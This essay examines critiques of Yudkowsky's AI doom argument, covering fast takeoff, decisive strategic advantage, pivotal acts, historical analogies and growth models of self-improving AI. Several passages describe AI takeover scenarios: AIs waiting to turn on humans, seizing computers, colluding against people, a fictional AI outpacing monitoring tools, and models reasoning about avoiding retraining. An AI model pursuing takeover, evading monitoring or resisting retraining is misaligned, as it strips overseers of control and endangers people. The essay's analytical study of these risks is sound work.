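# Critiques of Yudkowsky's AI doom argument: sudden self-improvement, unlimited power and pivotal acts

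## The argument that critics dispute

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence who argues that an AI far more capable than humans would, by default, kill everyone. In 2000 he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2025 he and its president, Nate Soares, made the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His writing did much to create the field of AI safety, which studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, but much of the field rejects parts of his argument. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier calls sudden self-improvement probably the most controversial premise among people who worry seriously about superintelligent AI.

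A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky thinks one could well come about through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design or train better AI, which then helps more with the next round. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for anything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing most of it, and credits the term to Yudkowsky's writing of 2001. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop sharply speeds up AI progress. Foom is Yudkowsky's version, in which the explosion takes days to months and happens inside one project while everyone else falls behind. That project, or its AI, would then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all other actors together.

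None of these follows automatically from the one before. Progress could stay steady even if AI wrote most of its successor's code, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. A sharp speed-up could also happen at five companies at once, without any of them gaining a large lead.

### The steps of the argument

The numbering below is a reconstruction. Yudkowsky himself tends to argue from lists of separate points.

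1. AI can improve AI. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that is good enough at intellectual work can do it.
2. The gains compound fast and locally. Each round makes the next one quicker or larger, and one project gets far ahead before others can copy it.
3. The resulting system can defeat humanity, even if it starts with little more than an internet connection.
4. Its goals will not be ours, and almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and remove whatever might switch it off.
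5. There is no second try. The first failure with a system this strong kills the people who would have learned from it.
6. Other projects will soon be able to build the same thing, so someone has to stop all of them first.

The claim about goals is separate from the claims about speed and power, because we can't infer what an AI would use its abilities for from how quickly it gains them. Yudkowsky has said that a very fast takeoff could go well or badly, depending on the AI's goals. There is separate evidence on whether developers can give an AI the right goals, and someone could reject foom entirely and still think they can't.

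### From Good to *If Anyone Builds It*

The mathematician I. J. Good supplied the first two steps in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Such a machine could design better machines, Good reasoned, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". It would be the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes this condition when quoting the passage, but Yudkowsky's later quotation leaves it out. Good also advised the opposite of what Yudkowsky now recommends, claiming at the start of the paper that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

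Yudkowsky's early view was closer to Good's than to his own later one. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, he founded his institute to build safe advanced AI, citing its enormous potential benefits. Collier writes that Yudkowsky soon became more worried about the risks and changed the institute's purpose to match.

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary firm that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can "take over the world", and asked what could make such a plan credible. The debate separated two questions that Good's passage combines: how fast AI improves, and whether one team or the whole economy improves it. Yudkowsky also insisted that "Friendly", his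 word for a safe AI, described the AI's values and not its power, so a mind more powerful than any rival could still be Friendly.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treated Good's "unquestionably" as an open question and asked what return an AI would get from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. His example was Enrico Fermi's nuclear pile of 1942, in which each neutron produced 1.0006 new ones on average. Because a small share of the neutrons arrive late, the reaction doubled only every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to watch it and shut it down. If the pile had reached 1.0006 without the late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The pace therefore depends on both the gain from each round and the time the round takes, and the same two quantities matter for AI.

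Yudkowsky offered the pile as an illustration and said that he was not arguing by analogy. He then described three ways AI could develop. AI research might hit sharply diminishing returns and fizzle. AI might gradually raise the growth rate of the whole economy. He defended the third possibility, that a single system might immediately reinvest its gains, by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing more computers, and pull far ahead.

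In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky put less emphasis on the speed of self-improvement and more on the consequences of failure. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work.) He wrote that most of the danger comes from having to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means, roughly, that an AI's goals fit what its makers intend, and the first critical try is the first time anyone runs a system able to kill everybody. Yudkowsky described self-improvement as one of several ways an AI could become that dangerous. It could also manipulate people, or pay someone to assemble proteins it had ordered by email. He also predicted that within two years of the leading project gaining the ability to destroy the world, five more would have it. From this he concluded that the leader must carry out a pivotal act, a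 single action that removes the danger of anyone else building an uncontrolled superintelligence.

The 2025 book keeps the conclusion but drops parts of the earlier argument. Collier recalls that the younger Yudkowsky pictured hand-coded programs and was sceptical of neural networks. Yudkowsky and Soares now base their argument on systems that developers grow through training without understanding how they work inside. They also allow for many superhuman AIs instead of one. *AGI Ruin* left prevention to whoever builds AGI first, but they now ask governments for a verified worldwide halt to large-scale AI development.

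Collier criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for keeping the same conclusion when so much about AI has changed. Max Harms of MIRI, in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), agrees with this description but sees no fault in it, because he thinks the dynamics of superintelligence never depended on a particular design. But if no AI design could undermine the argument, observations of existing systems cannot do much to confirm it either.

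### What depends on a fast takeoff

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call foom, a self-improving leap to superintelligence, "decently likely" but say their conclusion does not need it. Their argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us. Speed matters to them mainly as a reason to act early. They return to the nuclear example to argue that smooth progress can still end abruptly, since a little more uranium can turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away.

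They are right about the logic, at least for some of the conclusions.

| Conclusion | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| AI eventually surpasses humans | Continued progress, whoever produces it | Self-improvement; foom |
| One AI or its owner gains a decisive strategic advantage | Great power and a lead that rivals cannot close, which foom would supply | Any claim about goals |
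| Humanity loses control to AI | AIs strong enough to win, with goals unlike ours, and no correction in time | Foom; a single dominant AI |
| Extinction is nearly certain | All of the above row, plus the failure of every safeguard and every lesson from weaker systems | Foom in the strict sense |
| One project must stop all the others | Near-certain disaster otherwise, rivals close behind, and no agreement among governments | Foom |

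In a passage Harms quotes, the book describes a slow loss of control in which thousands of superhuman AIs operate around the world and wait until turning on humans would succeed. This scenario doesn't require any single system to leap ahead of the others.

Slower progress does give people more chances to notice a mistake and fix it. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, argues that developers can evolve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Will there be warning shots?*, that warnings may well come but people will probably waste them. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so early incidents look minor. A real disaster would almost have to come from a weaker system, and people could draw the wrong lesson from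 it. If a terrorist made a bioweapon with AI's help, companies might demand freedom to build a stronger AI for defence. They also point to laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, which they say was continuing largely unchecked in August 2025, five years after COVID. These worries are reasonable, but they are predictions about politics, and they support the claim that people might waste a warning much better than the claim that they will.

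The dispute over whether humanity gets only one try is partly about what counts as a try. Harms means one try at a superintelligence that could take over the world. A failure with a weaker system may teach people something, but it doesn't count. On this definition, the claim that there is only one try follows from the claim about the superintelligence's power, regardless of how quickly AI improves. He compares the situation to deflecting a killer asteroid, where earlier spaceflight helps but humanity still has only one chance.

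How much the earlier practice is worth depends heavily on how fast AIs improve. If they improve gradually, the last system that people can safely test will resemble the first one that they can't. Harms allows for this but thinks the resemblance could fail, because an AI too weak to take over has no use for planning a takeover. The first dangerous AI might therefore also be the first to scheme seriously. He considers the question hard to judge. An intermediate case, raised in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an AI with a 10% chance of success that tries anyway because it expects stronger successors. Its failure would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show how a system with a 95% chance would behave.

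In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier withdrew her claim that the book depends on foom. She kept a narrower claim, that the book needs some radical discontinuity between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. She thinks it needs this because Yudkowsky and Soares set out to show that superintelligence will kill everyone and that no current plan can prevent it, while gradual progress would leave too much room for other outcomes. She would have agreed with the weaker claim that superintelligence brings an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying.

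The book's takeover story partly supports each side. Its AI, Sable, doesn't go through an intelligence explosion until it already controls the planet, and Harms says this was deliberate, to show that the argument doesn't need one. The takeover doesn't involve nanotechnology either. But Sable, whose makers have combined several technical advances, changes a good deal in a single sixteen-hour run and develops ways of thinking that their monitoring tools cannot follow. Defenders in the comments point out that real models were already producing thoughts about avoiding retraining in 2024, and that a change that added no ability might also break the monitoring.

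The book does not rely on foom to argue that a misaligned superintelligence would be lethal, but its claim that no current plan could work depends on a smaller jump, in which the safeguards fail at about the time failure becomes fatal.

### Too fast, too powerful, morally unacceptable

Critics often raise three objections in one breath, although a person can hold any of them without the others.

The objection that AI cannot improve itself so suddenly bears on the first two steps of the argument. Someone who accepts it may still expect AI to overtake humans over several decades and take control at the end. But the objection weakens the case for a pivotal act. A project whose AI improved suddenly and had the right goals could easily stop its rivals. If improvement is slower, the leading project may lack the strength to stop anyone, and governments have more time to act instead.

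Even if foom happens, critics can still object that no AI would be so powerful. A system might become brilliant within a week and then have to wait months for experiments and factories. Collier doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world, partly because the biologists she has asked are extremely sceptical that the engineering in MIRI's stories could work without many slow trials. If AI progress were slow, the claim that an AI could take over would be harder to support, because people could defend themselves with other AIs that were nearly as strong, provided those AIs were on their side.

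Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book says it leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually win, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. These are questions of fact. The moral objection is different, because someone could accept all of the book's factual claims and still deny that people may do whatever prevents extinction. A pivotal act need not kill anyone, but critics have in mind passages such as the one in *AGI Ruin* where Yudkowsky says he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He was explaining how low a safety standard he would accept, and how far he thinks current methods fall short of even that. The facts still matter to the moral question, because how much harm anyone could justify depends on how likely extinction is otherwise.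 Two people with the same moral principles could disagree about the same act if one put the chance of extinction at 99% and the other at 5%.

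## Comparisons with evolution, economic growth and earlier technology

Nobody has seen an AI improve itself into a superintelligence, so both sides argue from past examples. Yudkowsky's main example is the evolution of the human brain, while his critics prefer economic growth and the history of inventions.

### Brains and chimpanzees

Chimpanzee brains are built much like ours, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky thinks this shows that a modest change in an animal's brain can hugely change what the animal can do. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives a more careful version of the argument, in which evolution may have produced a jump in the returns to intelligence even if intelligence itself rose smoothly.

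Yudkowsky developed the argument in his 2013 paper to counter the view that the computing power needed for intelligence grows exponentially, so that each equal gain takes, say, ten times as much as the one before. If that were true, self-improvement would stall.

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky thinks better algorithms explain most of the difference in ability, because natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if larger brains had been enough. But the fourfold difference still limits how much extra brain tissue the improvement can have required. Our ancestors went from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* in about five million years without needing anything like a hundredfold increase in brain size, even though they had better algorithms to run.

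Yudkowsky then borrows an argument from economics. The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, which could go to the immune system instead. Selection should push a species towards a balance in which an extra unit of energy gives the same advantage wherever the body uses it. Suppose a mutation then lets the brain do the same work on 19%. If more thinking were of little use, or if extra neurons added little thinking, the brain should shrink and leave more energy for other organs. But our ancestors' brains grew, so Yudkowsky infers that extra thinking was worth the energy and that better algorithms made extra neurons more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. An AI might therefore make large gains just by acquiring computers that already exist.

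He admits that we can infer very little about quantities from this. Difficult births may explain why heads stopped growing, but Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, which suggests that selection for size has been weak recently. We also can't tell from the fossils whether extra neurons stopped adding intelligence or extra intelligence stopped leading to more descendants.

I don't think the fossil record alone is evidence about recursive self-improvement, because natural selection improved hominid brains and no hominid used a better brain to design the next one.

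Yudkowsky connects the fossil evidence to AI by arguing that humans got all their compounding growth from farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite their mental algorithms, while an AI could do all three. This is a reason to expect faster growth from AI than from people, but it depends on what software can do rather than on the fossil evidence.

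A critic can also reply that humans owe their advantage over chimpanzees to their far greater numbers and to language, which lets them accumulate knowledge over centuries. On this view, such a gain happens only once, so nobody should expect a better brain to produce a second jump of the same size.

Yudkowsky sets out a strong version of this objection, in which going from no shared knowledge to 1% sharing might matter more than going from 1% to 99%. A thousand people who share a little could then outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share perfectly would still lose to a hundred million who share imperfectly. AIs that copy whole skills to one another would therefore gain less than enthusiasts expect. He answers that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech did, which would be odd if humans had already crossed the important threshold.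 He accepts that our ancestors crossed thresholds, but is extremely sceptical that a species unable to rewrite its own source code has crossed all the big ones. He also concedes that growth records can hardly confirm or refute such claims. The chimpanzee comparison is a single observation that fits one threshold as well as many.

### Growth that spread

In posts he exchanged with Yudkowsky in 2008, Hanson drew his comparison from economic history. He pointed out that tools often help to improve other tools, and that these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. At most three have ever changed the world economy's growth rate much. Farming and industry did spread at the expense of older ways of life, but the gaps between competitors were much smaller than when early life wiped out every rival form. Hanson thought the gaps were smaller mainly because information had become much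 harder to keep from competitors.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart assembled a skilled team to do that, and in 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in one demonstration. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because building good tools also takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

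Hanson then said that a winner's lead grows when success depends on a few crucial design choices, or when past wins make the next one easier. It shrinks when rivals can copy the winner, and when firms buy their inputs from one another, since the winner's suppliers share in its gains.

Yudkowsky agreed with the list but thought farming set too low a standard for comparison. He added recursivity, his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. He thought recursivity and accumulating advantage explained why human brains took over and Engelbart didn't. He also doubted that AI projects with different values would share their results as scientists had shared the mouse, and suggested that an AI might seize poorly defended computers and then keep other AIs off them. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs should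 accumulate more advantage than human teams with tools.

The history of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, partly supports both Yudkowsky and the opposing theory that AI progress comes from thousands of small pieces. Yudkowsky cites the transformer as an insight that mattered a great deal by itself, which fits poorly with that theory. But the design's inventors at Google published it in 2017, and Google's competitors built their own models on it.

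In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson the view that the whole economy would speed up gradually, though Hanson hadn't confirmed this reading. On this view, a single AI would contribute very little progress compared with seven billion people. Yudkowsky doubts that people's efforts add up so well. Garry Kasparov once beat "The World" in a chess match, and Yudkowsky expects machines to combine their efforts much more efficiently than humans do. This weakens the idea that an economy would keep its lead over one AI because it has so many people. It doesn't show that one AI would beat many others, since they could combine their efforts efficiently too.

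*AGI continues default trends* explains why a breakthrough in one place barely increases an economy's total output. If an economy had 100 equally important parts and one grew tenfold, the total would rise by only 9%. Flight and nuclear weapons advanced suddenly because they depended on fairly simple physical principles, whereas economies and computers combine many interacting components. How far this applies to foom depends on whether AI research is more like one component or the whole economy. An AI that could improve itself using only its existing software and machines would avoid most of this averaging, but one that needed new chips, power stations and experiments could improve only as fast as the slowest of these allowed.

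Even Hanson's version is fast by ordinary standards. He predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

### What evolution was selecting for

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* therefore regards the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as the main defender of gradual progress today. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano revived some of Hanson's arguments and added his own.

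His alternative explanation is that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution selected them for survival and reproduction, never for technological ability. What a process selects for can improve smoothly while a side effect changes abruptly. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures" argument and criticizes how little scrutiny such an influential idea had received.

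Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that the explanation does not change the important fact that selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans produced a brain that could also build nuclear plants. He argued that because natural selection adds genes slowly, a fairly small addition to something like a chimpanzee must have produced all of those abilities together. Designs with that property therefore exist, whatever evolution was selecting for, and AI developers might come across one. He allowed that progress with current training methods may be somewhat smoother, because they learn shallower patterns from enormous amounts of data.

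Both points can be true. Yudkowsky has good grounds for saying that such designs are possible. Christiano's claim is about what people will find first, and a developer looking for general ability may well build a clumsy version long before an excellent one.

Christiano's second argument, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, is that a worse version of something is easier to build and that a worse AGI would have almost as large an impact. The essay identifies nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception. Christiano made gradual takeoff measurable by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even in this gradual takeoff, AI would be transforming the world before superintelligence arrived.

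Yudkowsky accepts that weaker AIs will come first but denies that their effects must be proportionate to their abilities. For example, Fermi's nuclear pile was almost self-sustaining an hour before it was fully so, and no earlier company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and 10% of its market value. He also thinks that regulation and slow adoption would keep the effects of weaker AIs from showing up in economic statistics, so growth might stay at about 5% a year until the day everyone dies.

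The Amazon example is weaker than the nuclear one because a dominant shop grows partly by taking customers from similar shops. Christiano's argument requires only that the earlier technology was useful, and online shopping was. Yudkowsky's prediction about growth has a different problem. He expects weak AIs to leave the economy almost unchanged, but so would someone who thinks AI will never matter much.

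### How often technology jumps

Researchers can count cases across many technologies instead of trading examples. For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), researchers gathered cases from their own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs.

They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If a new invention now takes it to 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was over 100 years, and robust if, in their judgement, it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

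Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 had a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all of the large, robust jumps, and Katja Grace discusses each of them in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020).

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once | Part of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | About 2,100 | A cable replaced ships |
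| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About 350, for military loads | Planes finally had the range |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 | New physics, a chain reaction and huge spending |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 | Flying that far unpowered requires great speed |
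| *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship | Ship size | About 400 | The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel wanted one |

The count can't be used as the probability of a jump in AI, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They describe the result as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a separate list of 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have made big jumps. If a closer look confirmed a third of those, 4 of the 50 would have a large and robust jump. That is 8%, compared with AI Impacts' 32%, and according to the essay even 8% is probably too high.

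How sudden an advance looks depends as much on the measure as on the technology. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were enormously more powerful for their weight but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive effect. The expected trend also affects the result. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were following the faster-than-exponential curve that fits the British navy's ships. That curve pointed to ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, but the *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for about four decades.

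Grace found more jumps in secondary features of a product, such as its size, than in measures of how well it did its main job. Christiano would predict this if steady effort towards a goal makes progress smoother, although Grace lists that as a question still to check. The Atlantic crossings look more like Yudkowsky's picture. Planes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but this didn't affect the crossing record until they could reach the other side. Grace adds, however, that anyone following the progress of rockets could have foreseen the missile jump, even though it was abrupt.

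Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither jumped ahead by more than ten years' worth of progress. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the current boom, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Yudkowsky would choose AlphaGo, which broke the trend in the game of Go, or AlphaFold 2, whose predictions of protein shapes astonished specialists.

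Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would give gradualists a reason to expect further fast progress.

### How much a lead is worth

A jump in a technology doesn't by itself leave one project in control of it. Nuclear weapons were the largest jump in the table, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the first American test.

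AI companies are now much closer together than foom would require. Several train models of broadly similar ability, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail them. Researchers change employers, companies publish some of their methods, and competitors can study any product on sale, all of which are leaks of the kind Hanson described. This is evidence that no project has already pulled away, but it is weaker evidence about a future in which AI does the research.

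How far ahead a lead of a few months puts a company depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart. To take two illustrative rates, if capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19% ahead, and if it doubles every week, the leader is more than 8,000 times as capable. The follower would still reach the leader's current level three months later, unless the leader used the time to stop it. Leaks might also slow down once AI does the work, since an AI doesn't change employers and a company could keep its best system for internal use, as Hanson's imaginary firm planned to do with its tools. But a rival that stole a finished model could close the whole gap in a day, which no rival could have done to Engelbart's team.

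A small lead today does not rule out local foom, but a three-month lead would be dangerous only if progress became very fast. Using the current race to rule out foom assumes that research will continue at roughly its present speed, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

Competition among many AIs would not automatically protect humans either. Hanson himself says that farmers displaced hunters, and they did so without any single farm taking over the world. Humans also displaced chimpanzees without a coordinated plan, and the competition and fighting among humans did little to help the chimpanzees. The chimpanzee comparison, which Yudkowsky uses for a sudden leap in ability, is therefore poor evidence that one AI will leave all the others behind, but it does support his worry about what happens to the less capable side.

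AIs that weren't on people's side might still protect them if the AIs needed human labour and property enough. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that competitors who can make binding agreements may share the proceeds of a risky venture. AIs could make such agreements with one another and leave humans out.

### Choosing the comparison

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky recommends against arguing from supposed historical parallels. He asks each side to state the return it expects from each kind of investment in intelligence, then check which past observations would rule that out. Used this way, even a single case can be evidence against a general claim. Human evolution counts against the claim that better minds always need exponentially more hardware. Engelbart's career counts against the claim that a good plan for improving one's own tools is enough to take over the world, and the telegraph shows that a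 technology can produce two thousand years' worth of progress in a day.

None of these cases shows how likely AI is to improve suddenly. There is one human species, there have been at most three great changes in economic growth, and most inventions could never design their successors. Yudkowsky can discount ships and bridges because they don't think, and Christiano can discount human evolution because nobody was breeding chimpanzees to do engineering. Both objections are fair, and history doesn't show which difference matters more. They did eventually find a question on which their views gave different odds: whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

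## Mathematical models of self-improving AI

In 2008 Yudkowsky described an AI whose task is to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI uses such an algorithm itself, so it can install any improvement it finds and start the next task with a better memory. This needs no new hardware and might take minutes. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's prediction from the same year that self-improvement, past a critical point, would reach superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less".

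Today's language models can't easily rewrite themselves like this. Their abilities are stored in billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and nobody can read them like source code. To build a better model, researchers think of a change, try it on small models, train a large one for weeks or months on thousands of chips, and test the result. An AI can help with all of this, but it still has to wait for the experiments and the training run to finish.

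Toby Ord's paper for Forethought gives examples of self-improvement loops that take from seconds to decades. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and tasks, in seconds. Designing a better method of pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Ord expects the fast loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because each affects only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Redesigning the scaffold, for example, doesn't change the model itself.

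Self-rewriting could become relevant again later. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs may become smart enough to edit their own weights, or that a trained AI may work out how to build a far more comprehensible one. But either would require an AI that is an excellent researcher, and the slow loop would probably have to produce that AI first.

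### The growth equation

Mathematical models of the loop often start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent r measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. If r is 1, an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth. If r is below 1, it improves less than twice as fast, and if r is above 1, more than twice as fast.

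The table starts with a capability of 1 and sets k to 1 a year.

| After | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 years | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 years | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 years | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. At r = 1.2, each takes about 13% less time, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. But at the end of the first year, the values in the three columns would be hard to tell apart with a rough measurement of capability.

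Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that once an AI works on itself, progress should either peter out or go foom, because anything in between would need almost exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. In the equation, this split appears only over very long periods. Capability becomes infinite for any r above 1, but with r = 1.05 this takes 20 years. After five years, capability is 315 with r = 1.05 and 87 with r = 0.95. Even with r = 0.8, it reaches 243 by year ten. For progress to peter out, r would have to be much lower, or capability would need a ceiling, which the equation doesn't include.

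### Where the exponent comes from

Ord derives r from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the progress lost when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. If λ were 0.5, four times as many researchers would make only twice as much progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances.

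When people do the research, better technology doesn't directly produce more researchers. With L fixed, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C, and let A stand for how much work the AI gets out of each unit of it. The workforce is then L = CA, so an AI that becomes twice as efficient doubles its own research staff. Replacing L with CA gives

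dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and therefore r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β, which means that the extra researchers contribute more than the harder problems take away. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.5, r would be 1.1.

Other papers on AI research use the letter r for λ divided by β. Both versions of r equal 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ a lot elsewhere. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.1, Ord's r is 1.5 and the other is 6, so putting 6 into the growth equation will greatly exaggerate the result.

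The A in this derivation stands for efficiency, not intelligence, so the company gets more and more researchers of the same quality, which Ord calls a labour explosion. He thinks the model is something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on becoming smarter, but he adds that nobody has really modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. The derivation also assumes that only the number of researchers and the difficulty of the problems limit progress. If the researchers also need ever more computing power for experiments, growth will be slower.

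### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the case for an intelligence explosion depends on growth assumptions that its supporters haven't justified. He considers it an extraordinary claim that self-improving AIs will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and he asks for extraordinary evidence. In one model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

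Thorstad compares such models with a 1960 forecast that extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The comparison is a good warning, but it only partly supports the sceptics. Ord notes that the economist Michael Kremer found the population's growth rate to have been roughly proportional to its size for most of the past million years. The curve behind the 1960 forecast had therefore described a huge increase quite well before it failed. An equation for AI could likewise hold long enough to matter, even if it fails long before reaching infinity.

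Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom's model is stronger. Bostrom assumes that an AI's research effort grows with its intelligence and that each improvement becomes easier as intelligence rises. Once the AI does most of the research, this amounts to r = 2. To support the second assumption, Bostrom supposes that AI systems double in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with past progress in chips and software. But the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept up the pace only by spending enormously more on it. This removes Bostrom's reason for choosing r = 2, although r could be much lower and still be above 1.

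Thorstad also uses the chip figures to argue that good ideas become harder to find. In drug research, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars paid for more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He doesn't think AI researchers would escape this, because the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever is working on it.

He is right about that, but β already represents the difficulty, and a loop can still run away if the workforce grows fast enough. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, a roughly three-millionfold increase over the 43 years in which the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold. If the number of chip researchers had grown in proportion to the power of the chips, it would have grown far more than necessary. But better chips didn't produce more engineers, and chipmakers also had to build increasingly expensive factories. The record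 therefore shows that falling research productivity is not enough to stop an AI loop from accelerating, but it doesn't show that one would accelerate.

Bottlenecks are a more serious obstacle to foom. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and the last tenth took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster. The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* applies similar arithmetic to staff. Automating 90% of research tasks would be like having ten times as many researchers, and automating all of them might multiply the workforce by about a hundred. But the new researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments, so they couldn't test all their ideas. The essay suggests that progress might double for several years, or that AI help might merely keep it going at its old pace.

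Luuk makes the related point that a more intelligent researcher can choose better ideas to test, but each test takes just as long. He accepts that trial and error can be much faster in purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, but some of its tests are slow, such as a training run that lasts three months.

These arguments make a leap within days hard to believe as long as AI progress depends on large training runs. They are less convincing against a large speed-up over a year or two, because AIs might shrink the bottleneck by learning as much from smaller experiments or finding ways to train with less compute. Even at Thorstad's tenfold limit, research would produce a decade of progress at the present rate every year.

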